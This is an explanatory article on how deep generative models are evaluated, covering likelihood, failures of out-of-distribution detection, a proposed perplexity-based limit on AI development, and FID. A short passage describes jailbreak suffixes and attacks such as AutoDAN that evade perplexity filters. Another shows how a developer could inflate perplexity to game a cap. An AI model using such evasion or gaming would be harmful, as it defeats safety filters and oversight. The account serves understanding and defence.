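# Generative modelling and the risks of generated content: how deep generative models are evaluated and what their failures mean for safety

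## What is a deep generative model, and what would make it a good one?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples and can then produce new items resembling them. Chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools all use such models. Developers measure how close the resemblance is to find out whether a model works, and anyone trying to tell a genuine photograph from a generated one relies on the remaining differences.

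A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, has 256 possible levels for each of three colours at every pixel. The number of possible pictures is therefore 7,399 digits long, and nearly all of these pictures look like static. Real photographs shrunk to that size make up a tiny fraction of them, and some kinds are more common than others. The data distribution, p, gives the probability that the real source produces each possible picture. Nobody knows p, but developers have a finite sample from it, the training set. They adjust the network's parameters to bring the model distribution, q, close to p. To generate an item, the model draws at random from q.

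An item's likelihood under a model is the probability that the model assigns to it, or the probability density if the values are continuous. A network can easily give any picture a positive score, but probabilities must add up to one, so turning a score into a probability means dividing it by the sum of the scores of all possible pictures. There are too many possible pictures to compute that sum. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main families of generative model as different ways around this problem.

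### How the main families produce an item

Autoregressive models build an item piece by piece. A language model of this kind takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), draws one, appends it and starts again. Each step needs a sum over the vocabulary only, which is easy, and the likelihood of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

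q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Generating text one token at a time is slow, since a text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental analysis of text generators, adds that a model working from left to right cannot easily revisit an early choice.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an item into a short list of numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the item from the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution can be decoded into a new item. Computing the exact likelihood would require adding up the contributions of every possible code, so developers instead maximise the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-likelihood. This bound is the accuracy of the reconstruction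 minus a penalty for codes that stray from the bell shape. VAE pictures are often blurry. In the standard version, as Lai and colleagues show, the decoder's best output for a given code is an average of the training pictures that could have produced that code, and averaging several different faces blurs their features.

Normalising flows generate a picture by passing random numbers through a chain of reversible transformations. Running the chain backwards on a real picture recovers the random numbers that would have produced it, so the picture's likelihood can be computed exactly. This likelihood is the density of those numbers, corrected for how much the transformations stretch or squeeze the space around them. For example, a step that doubles a region's volume halves the density there. Reversibility restricts the design of the network, and flows are hard to scale to large images.

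A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass, with a discriminator, which scores pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better, and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator scores as real. For a picture x, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the distribution of real pictures and q is the generator's distribution. When q matches p, this equals one half everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess. The procedure never computes q(x), so a GAN produces pictures but no likelihoods. GAN training is also notoriously unstable.

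Diffusion models are trained to restore corrupted data. For images, training adds noise of varying strength to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate the originals. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, so that coarse shapes appear before details. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes diffusion and the closely related technique of flow matching as learned transport, in which the network learns to move points so that a distribution of noise becomes the distribution of the data. For text, the corruption usually consists of masking tokens, and the network learns to fill in the blanks and can fill in several at a time. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that here too the exact log-likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it.

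Autoregressive models and flows give an exact likelihood, VAEs and diffusion models give a bound or an approximation, and GANs give none. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) compared most of these families and found that each makes trade-offs among running time, diversity and freedom of design.

Autoregressive models dominate text generation. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes attempts since 2021 to apply diffusion to language, and reports that in 2023 Gulrajani and Hashimoto found such a model 64 times less efficient to train than its autoregressive counterpart. Companies are still interested in diffusion because it can generate text quickly. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) presents an experimental Google model that generates text up to four times faster than the standard Gemma 4, but at lower quality. *Inception's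 Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mercury 3, a diffusion model from the company Inception, generates over 1,000 tokens a second.

Diffusion leads in images and video. *AttentionBender* (2026), a study of video generators, describes it as the dominant design in both commercial and open systems, ahead of GANs in stability, fidelity and diversity. The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) also calls it currently dominant. But the boundaries between families are blurring. Most current video systems compress their material with a VAE, then run diffusion on the compressed codes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator embedded in a chat model and described it as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E. *Qwen-Image-HD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines diffusion with autoregression. Its diffusion model generates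 a large picture tile by tile, with each tile depending on its upper and left neighbours and on a thumbnail of the scene so far.

### Measuring how far q is from p

Suppose a source produces three outcomes with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a model has learned q = (0.6, 0.4, 0), so it never produces the third outcome. This can happen by chance alone, because a training set of ten draws lacks the third outcome about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

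The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.2

That figure comes from the event "the third outcome occurs", which has probability 0.2 under p and 0 under q. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It sets an upper limit on how accurately any software can tell generated items from real ones.

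The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the result depends on which distribution supplies the average:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)], an average over real items

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)], an average over generated items

In KL(p‖q), the third outcome contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0), which is infinite, so the total is infinite however well the model fits the other two outcomes. In KL(q‖p), the third outcome contributes nothing because the model never produces it. The total is then 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.3), or about 0.32 bits.

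| Model | TV | KL(p‖q), bits | KL(q‖p), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0): third outcome missing | 0.20 | infinite | 0.32 |
| (0.59, 0.39, 0.02): third outcome too rare | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| (0.25, 0.15, 0.10), with the other 0.5 on a fourth outcome that never occurs in reality | 0.50 | 1.00 | infinite |

Giving the missing outcome a probability of 0.02 lowers KL(p‖q) from infinity to 0.43 bits but hardly changes the total variation distance. The model in the last row produces junk half the time, yet its KL(p‖q) is only one bit. This means that a compression scheme built on q would use one more bit per outcome, on average, than a scheme built on p.

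With real data nobody can calculate these quantities outright, because p is unknown. KL(p‖q) has a convenient property, however. It splits into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = −(average of log₂ q(x) over real items) − H(p)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so lowering KL(p‖q) means raising the average log-likelihood of real items, which we can estimate from a training set. Autoregressive models and flows do this directly, through maximum likelihood training, while VAEs and diffusion models maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. GAN training with an ideal discriminator instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to an equal mixture of the two. This divergence stays finite even where q misses part of the data entirely.

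### One bell curve, two peaks

If a model can represent p exactly and data are unlimited, the choice among these objectives makes no difference, since each reaches its minimum at q = p. In practice models are more limited, so the choice matters. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed this with a toy example in which they fitted a single bell curve to data with separate peaks. Minimising KL(p‖q) stretched the curve over all the peaks and the empty space between them. Minimising either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or another measure, maximum mean discrepancy, placed the curve on one peak and left out the rest. Random starting points led to the same results, so the difference came from the objective.

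A one-dimensional example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose half the data cluster around −3 and half around +3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. The bell curve with the highest likelihood has the same mean and variance as the full data set, so it centres on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A quarter of its output then falls between −1 and 1, where only about 2 per cent of the real data lie. A narrow curve fitted to the right-hand cluster avoids that error but produces almost nothing from the left half of the data. The wide curve is far better by KL(p‖q), at about 0.7 bits against 12 for the narrow curve, but worse by KL(q‖p), at 1.4 bits against 1.

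Which model is better depends on the task. Theis and colleagues point out that a model used for compression must assign some probability to every plausible image, because it may have to encode any of them. A model used to fill in the damaged part of a photograph may need to produce only one plausible result.

### What one may want from a model

Researchers describe these two failures in terms of fidelity, which is how closely individual outputs resemble real items, and diversity, which is how much of the variety in the real data the outputs cover. The wide curve covers both peaks but has poor fidelity, and the narrow curve has high fidelity but misses half the variety. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, lists the two as separate requirements for a good measure and warns against treating the ability to fool people as the ultimate test. A model can pass that test by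 producing a small range of convincing pictures or by reproducing its training examples. Common scores such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, combine fidelity and diversity into one number.

Accurate probabilities are a separate goal. They are needed for compression and for using a model to judge how plausible a given item is. Theis and colleagues found that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent in high dimensions, so good-looking output does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

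A good generative model should also produce something new. A program that stores a million photographs and returns one at random has perfect fidelity and plenty of diversity, but it creates nothing new. A viewer who didn't know the originals could not detect the copying from the output. Measuring the program's likelihood on photographs outside the store would reveal it, because the program gives them almost no probability.

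A model could have all four qualities and still produce harmful output. Accuracy, fidelity and diversity describe how q relates to p, and novelty describes how the outputs relate to the training set. p includes everything in its source, including abuse, dangerous instructions and intimate pictures of real people, so a model that matched p perfectly would produce such material as often as the source does. A generated picture can also look like a real photograph when the event in it never took place, which makes high fidelity useful to forgers.

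## What does a model's likelihood tell us, and what does it not?

Likelihood has a practical meaning: it gives the size to which a model could compress the data. An item with probability Q under the model needs about −log₂ Q bits, so well-predicted items take up little space. For pictures, researchers divide that figure by D, the number of values in the picture, and call the result bits per dimension:

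bits per dimension = −log₂ Q(x) / D

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, three for each pixel, and an uncompressed file uses 8 bits for each value. At 3.46 bits per dimension, the file would shrink from 3,072 bytes to about 1,330.

The counterpart for text is perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 1.54. Developers call this average the log-perplexity, the cross-entropy loss or simply the loss. Perplexity is its exponential, here 4.6, which means the model predicts this sentence as well as a random guess among 4.6 equally likely words at each step would.

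Pictures need one precaution that text does not. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but flows and many other image models assign a density to every point on a continuous scale. Such a model can cheat by placing a narrow spike of density on each whole number. Every time the spikes become half as wide, the density at the pixel values doubles and the score improves by one bit per dimension, without limit, although the model has learned nothing about pictures. Theis and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Spikes then no longer pay, because the noisy values fall all along the scale. The noise also gives the density a meaning. If Q(x) is the total probability that the model places on the unit cube above the picture x, then

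average of log q(x + noise) ≤ log Q(x)

because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The noisy score is therefore a cautious estimate of how well the model would compress the original files. Densities measured without the noise, or with different amounts of it, are not comparable.

### Fine scores with bad samples, and the reverse

Likelihood and the look of samples can come apart completely, as Theis and colleagues show with an argument by van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent image model and combine it with a source of pure static, so that the combination draws from the good model 1 per cent of the time and from the static 99 per cent of the time. Its probability for any picture is at least a hundredth of what the good model gives:

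log [0.01 q_good(x) + 0.99 q_static(x)] ≥ log q_good(x) − log 100

The log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, which is 4.61 nats (6.64 bits). Spread over 3,072 values, this is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Yet 99 of every 100 pictures from the combined model are static.

Ordinary differences between models are much larger than the penalty for producing static 99 per cent of the time. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a reduced version of a flow called Glow, small enough for one graphics processor. It scored 3.46 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, against 3.35 for the full version. That gap is about fifty times the penalty. By the same arithmetic, a language model that produced gibberish for 99 of every 100 documents would lose at most 0.005 nats per token on documents of a thousand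 tokens.

The penalty is small because likelihood is an average over real items, which never include static. Reserving only 1 per cent of the probability for sensible output lowers the log-likelihood just once per picture, and that reduction is spread over the picture's thousands of values.

Conversely, a lookup table that returns stored photographs at random produces good samples but has a very poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues add imperceptible noise to each picture from such a table. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by a typical 30 grey levels in each dimension. Encoding the new photograph with the table then takes about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for a model that treats all pictures as equally likely and so produces only static.

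Replacing the static with the lookup table gives a model with almost the same likelihood as before, and 99 per cent of its samples look real. Almost any model can therefore be made to produce convincing samples while losing at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues acknowledge an earlier experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which likelihood correlated with the ability to fool human observers. But that experiment used small image patches, and every model had been trained to minimise KL(p‖q), so the correlation may not hold for models trained in other ways.

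Likelihood is still a reasonable measure for tasks that need probabilities. The model that produces static 99 per cent of the time can still repair a damaged photograph well. Its good component typically assigns the undamaged part a log-likelihood hundreds or thousands of nats higher than the static component does. This overwhelms the 99-to-1 odds in favour of static, so the repair comes almost entirely from the good component. The static is therefore a problem mainly when the user asks the model for a new item instead of starting from a real one.

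GANs and some other models have no computable likelihood, so for years researchers estimated it from samples. In the Parzen window method, they generated a set of pictures, typically 10,000, placed a small bell curve on each, and measured the likelihood of real test pictures under the sum of the curves. Theis and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits from MNIST. Samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, a GAN 225, and an early diffusion model 220. K-means, a simple method that clusters the training pictures and uses the average of each cluster, scored 313, higher than samples from the true distribution.

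The method probably scores averages higher than real examples because averages lie closer to new digits. If the digits in a cluster scatter around its centre with variance σ² in each of D directions, a new digit lies at an average squared distance of Dσ² from the centre, but 2Dσ² from another digit in the cluster. Taking more samples does not solve the problem, since even on patches of 6 by 6 pixels, with a very large number of samples, the estimate stayed far from the true likelihood. Theis and colleagues advise against the method, and model rankings based on it deserve little trust.

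### House numbers that score higher than photographs

Accurate probabilities are useful for safety. A classifier trained on chest X-rays will return a diagnosis for any picture, including a photograph of a car. Bishop suggested in 1994 that a second model could protect a classifier by estimating each input's density under the training distribution and rejecting inputs with a low density. This would detect out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than the training data.

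Nalisnick and colleagues tested the assumption behind this idea. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and ships, and measured its likelihood on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They made the same comparison between FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing and MNIST's handwritten digits. All figures are in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

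| Training set | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images | The same unfamiliar images, under a Glow trained on their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 | 1.262 |

The flow trained on photographs gave house numbers (SVHN) a much higher likelihood than new photographs, or even its own training photographs, which scored 3.386 bits per dimension. The gap between the house numbers and the test photographs is about 3,300 bits per picture. The whole histogram of SVHN scores had shifted towards high likelihood, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap. A filter that rejects low-likelihood inputs would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the photographs.

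Nalisnick and colleagues also observed the effect with another flow, RNVP, and, in both dataset pairs above, with a PixelCNN (an autoregressive image model) and a VAE. Glow also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training data when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet, it did the same for SVHN by a wide margin and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. Stopping training early did not help, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

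The reverse pairing behaved as one would hope. A Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models Due to a Distribution Mismatch*, found that the official training and test portions of SVHN do not come from the same distribution. The difference hardly affects digit classification but distorts likelihood scores, so they published a new split. This casts some doubt on the figure of 2.057, which comes from a model trained on one portion and tested on the other. It does not affect the main result, because the flow trained on CIFAR-10 never used the SVHN training portion, and dataset pairs without SVHN show the same pattern.

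### Why simple images score well

The identity that splits KL divergence into log-likelihood and entropy explains both the effect and its one-sidedness. Encoding pictures from any source r with the model q takes H(r) + KL(r‖q) bits on average. The first term is the source's entropy, which is higher for more varied sources, and the second is the number of extra bits needed when q is a model of something else. House numbers consist largely of smooth patches of colour, so their entropy is low. A flow trained on them needs 2.057 bits per dimension, which is an upper limit on that entropy. Using the CIFAR-10 flow instead would have to add more than 1.4 bits per dimension before house numbers looked less likely than photographs, but it adds only 0.33. Much of what a flow learns from photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, also applies to house numbers.

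When a model of house numbers is tested on photographs instead, both terms lower the likelihood, which helps the alarm. Photographs have high entropy, and the model's poor fit to them adds a penalty.

Nalisnick and colleagues reached a related explanation by analysing simplified flows, which stretch space by the same amount for every picture. Near the centre of the data, such a model's log-density falls roughly with the squared distance from that centre. Data that cluster tightly around the same centre therefore receive a higher average log-density than data that are spread widely. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less. Lowering the contrast of a picture, which moves it towards the average grey, also raises its likelihood.

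A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives a typical picture of a house number a far higher likelihood than a typical photograph, yet it does not generate house numbers, because there are far fewer typical house-number pictures than typical photographs. If house-number pictures have an entropy of 2.057 bits per dimension, then across 3,072 dimensions there are roughly 2^(2.057 × 3,072) typical ones. If the flow gives each of them a probability of about 2^(−2.389 × 3,072), their total probability is around 2^(−1,020). Typical photographs are individually less likely, but there are enough of them to make up practically all of the model's output.

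A standard Gaussian distribution behaves the same way. In 3,072 dimensions, its log-density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. The squared distance of a random sample averages 3,072, so the log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about 55 units from the centre, and practically none comes within 50, because the region near the centre has so little volume. If the dimensions were pixel brightnesses, the most likely image would be a uniform average grey, but the model would practically never produce it.

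Large diffusion models show this more strikingly. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) built a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards regions of high density. Its pictures had a much higher likelihood than ordinary samples, but were often blurry or cartoon-like, depending on the noise level at which it steered. The training data contained no such pictures. Cartoons have flat areas and few details, so the result fits the simplicity account and extends it to the family of models that now leads in image generation.

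Density also depends on how the data is represented. If a number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every value has the same density. Its square carries the same information, but the density of the square is highest near 0 and falls towards 1. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) uses this fact to show that a change of representation can make almost any point look likely or unlikely, even when the model has learned the distribution perfectly. The objection is weaker for stored image files, because their pixel values are whole numbers and relabelling those values does not change a file's probability. But someone still chose the resolution and colour scale, and nothing guarantees that the improbable files are the ones a safety engineer would call unfamiliar.

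*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to estimation error instead. If the source of CIFAR-10 never yields house numbers, a perfect model would give them zero probability, and a likelihood-based alarm would detect them. This is correct, but maximum likelihood training barely penalises the error. By the count above, the misplaced probability totals about 2^(−1,020), so removing it would improve the model's likelihood on photographs by far too little for any training procedure to register. Simplicity and the geometry of high dimensions determine which pictures receive that probability.

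### Repairing the alarm

Several methods try to remove the effect of a picture's simplicity on its likelihood. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) takes the picture's compressed size under the model and subtracts its size under an ordinary lossless compressor, such as PNG. The size under the compressor is a rough estimate of H(r) in the identity above, so the difference is closer to the penalty KL(r‖q). *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) takes the ratio of the model's likelihood to that of a second generative model, trained on deliberately corrupted copies of the data so that it learns the general background statistics but little about the objects. The paper measures success by the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger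 than a random familiar one, where guessing gives 0.5. With clothing as the familiar pictures and digits as the unfamiliar ones, raw likelihood achieved 0.089 and the ratio achieved 0.994.

Another fix is to treat a suspiciously high likelihood as a warning too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues returned to the problem in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), with a test that compares the average likelihood of a batch of inputs with the value expected for the training data and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. The test would flag house numbers. But it works best on batches, and it can miss an unfamiliar source whose average likelihood is close to that of the training data. The modest gap between ImageNet and CIFAR shows that such close matches occur.

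*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which a picture can vary while remaining plausible under the model. An out-of-distribution picture, such as a house number, may lie in a region of high density that is so thin it holds almost no probability. A low number of directions indicates such a region. The paper reports better out-of-distribution detection than comparable methods based on likelihood.

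Others computed likelihood on a network's internal features instead of on pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels more than what a picture shows, and that flows trained on the internal features of an image-recognition network detect such data better. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, used a diffusion model to compute likelihoods in the feature space of a pretrained network and matched the best existing methods. They concluded that likelihood is a sound measure but should not be computed on pixels.

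This last approach looks the most promising, because the features already discard much of the fine texture that dominates the likelihood of raw pixels. But the alarm can detect only differences that the feature network preserves, and people chose that network with certain kinds of pictures in mind. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar sources matter. A high score on clothing against digits, or on photographs against house numbers, is evidence about those pairs, so an engineer who wants to guard an X-ray classifier still has to test the alarm on the kinds of faulty or foreign input that the clinic is likely to produce.

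An alarm based on raw likelihood makes systematic errors that are worrying in a safety system. It tends to pass inputs that are smooth, dim or low in contrast, which is the kind of image a fogged lens or a failing camera produces.

Likelihood can also fail to flag harmful text. Some attacks on chatbots add a string of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request, which makes the chatbot more likely to comply. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that these strings have extremely high perplexity, so a filter can catch them, although a plain threshold also rejected many harmless prompts. *AutoDAN* (Zhu et al., 2023) then generated attacks that read as ordinary sentences and passed perplexity filters. Attackers can choose their input, and harmful text with high likelihood is easy to find. Tools for recognising generated text also rely on likelihood and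 have their own difficulties.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In 2026 likelihood entered the debate over how to limit AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September for AI developers to slow down together, but there was no agreed way to measure the speed, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Developers could therefore agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg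 Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also urged developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, which companies normally keep secret. The models were tested on internal OpenAI source code that they had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with recent models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to a perplexity of about 2.7, and the range OpenAI expects is equivalent to about 2.0. At 2.0, predicting each token of unfamiliar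 code would be, on average, as hard as guessing a coin toss.

These are measurements on real data, which is what likelihood is best suited for. Perplexity also changes smoothly and does not saturate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan objected to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. oaoage's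 *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models also changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering.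 Perplexity began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3.

Measuring the likelihood of the finished model instead of the pretrained one would not solve this, for the same reason that Theis and colleagues' mixture could produce static and still score well. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance that a model writes a correct thousand-token solution from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The model goes from useless to reliable for a user, but the log-likelihood of the correct solutions rises by at most 4.61 nats, or about 0.005 nats per token.

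Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on pretraining would slow progress. It fitted the scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on a general capability index to the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov concludes that, if the result transfers to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent of the current speed. A cap may slow progress less than this estimate suggests, because the 19 models come from a period when developers could improve both stages of training, and a cap would push money and researchers towards the stage that remained free.

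Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that he expects reinforcement learning to carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour, and that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on perplexity alone would discourage the safer route to a capable model.

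A developer could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could be extremely capable. A less obvious method is to mix 10 per cent of uniform random choice into each prediction. This would raise the log-perplexity by up to 0.105, nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to 0.8, without changing the model's most likely token at any step. An auditor who inspected the code would notice this trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change is a trick, for example when a company adopts a training objective other than predicting the next token.

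Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so, as oaoage reports, only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a document into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 nat per token, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 1.2. The second model has the higher log-perplexity but predicts the document better, because its total loss is 240 nats rather than 250. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the published curve does not correct for this.

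These problems seem solvable. Ivanov converted all the scores to a scale that does not depend on the tokens, and the main result was nearly the same for web text, code and a mix of other material. Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's curve partly reflects a growing share of code in the training data. Ivanov's result weakens that criticism, but evidence from open models cannot show what happened at OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the leading companies.

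A harder problem is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, without using them in full-scale runs. Capabilities could then jump quickly if the limit were relaxed or one company broke it, and in the meantime the unused methods could leak or be stolen. Larsen and colleagues also want limits on research into training algorithms. Kaplan proposes tracking three quantities alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

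Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, even in its simplest form, because it would gain some time and create a standard that developers could amend. They rate it below other proposals for slowing development. They also support it only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, and Pachocki's proposal does not specify one.

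## What do scores computed from samples measure, and when do they mislead?

Likelihood is a poor guide to how a model's pictures look, and a GAN doesn't provide a likelihood. Image researchers therefore judge most generators by comparing a batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones. They pass each picture through a neural network trained for another task and compare the intermediate values it computes, called features. They use features rather than pixels because shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many of its pixel values but nothing a viewer would notice.

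### FID, step by step

The most widely used score of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). Its features come from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Each picture yields 2,048 features. Averaging every feature over the real pictures gives a list of means, m1. A covariance matrix, S1, records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The same calculation on the generated pictures gives m2 and S2. Then

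FID = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr(S1 + S2 − 2(S1 S2)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second is zero when the covariances match and positive when they differ; Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. Researchers typically generate 50,000 pictures and compare them with the training set.

Generated items can be easy to recognise even when a model's FID is perfect. With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the real values are −1 half the time and +1 half the time, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A model that draws its values from a standard normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is 0. About two thirds of its output falls between −1 and +1, where there are no real data. The total variation distance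 between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, and a detector that checked for exactly −1 or +1 would practically never make a mistake.

The wide bell curve fitted earlier to clusters at −3 and +3 would also score 0, for the same reason. The 2017 paper kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons".

FID also depends heavily on the number of pictures. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared two sets of real photographs from CIFAR-10. The score was 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. FID uses a covariance matrix of 2,048 features for each set. Each matrix has about two million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them push the score up. Two FIDs are comparable only if they use the same sample size, reference set and software.

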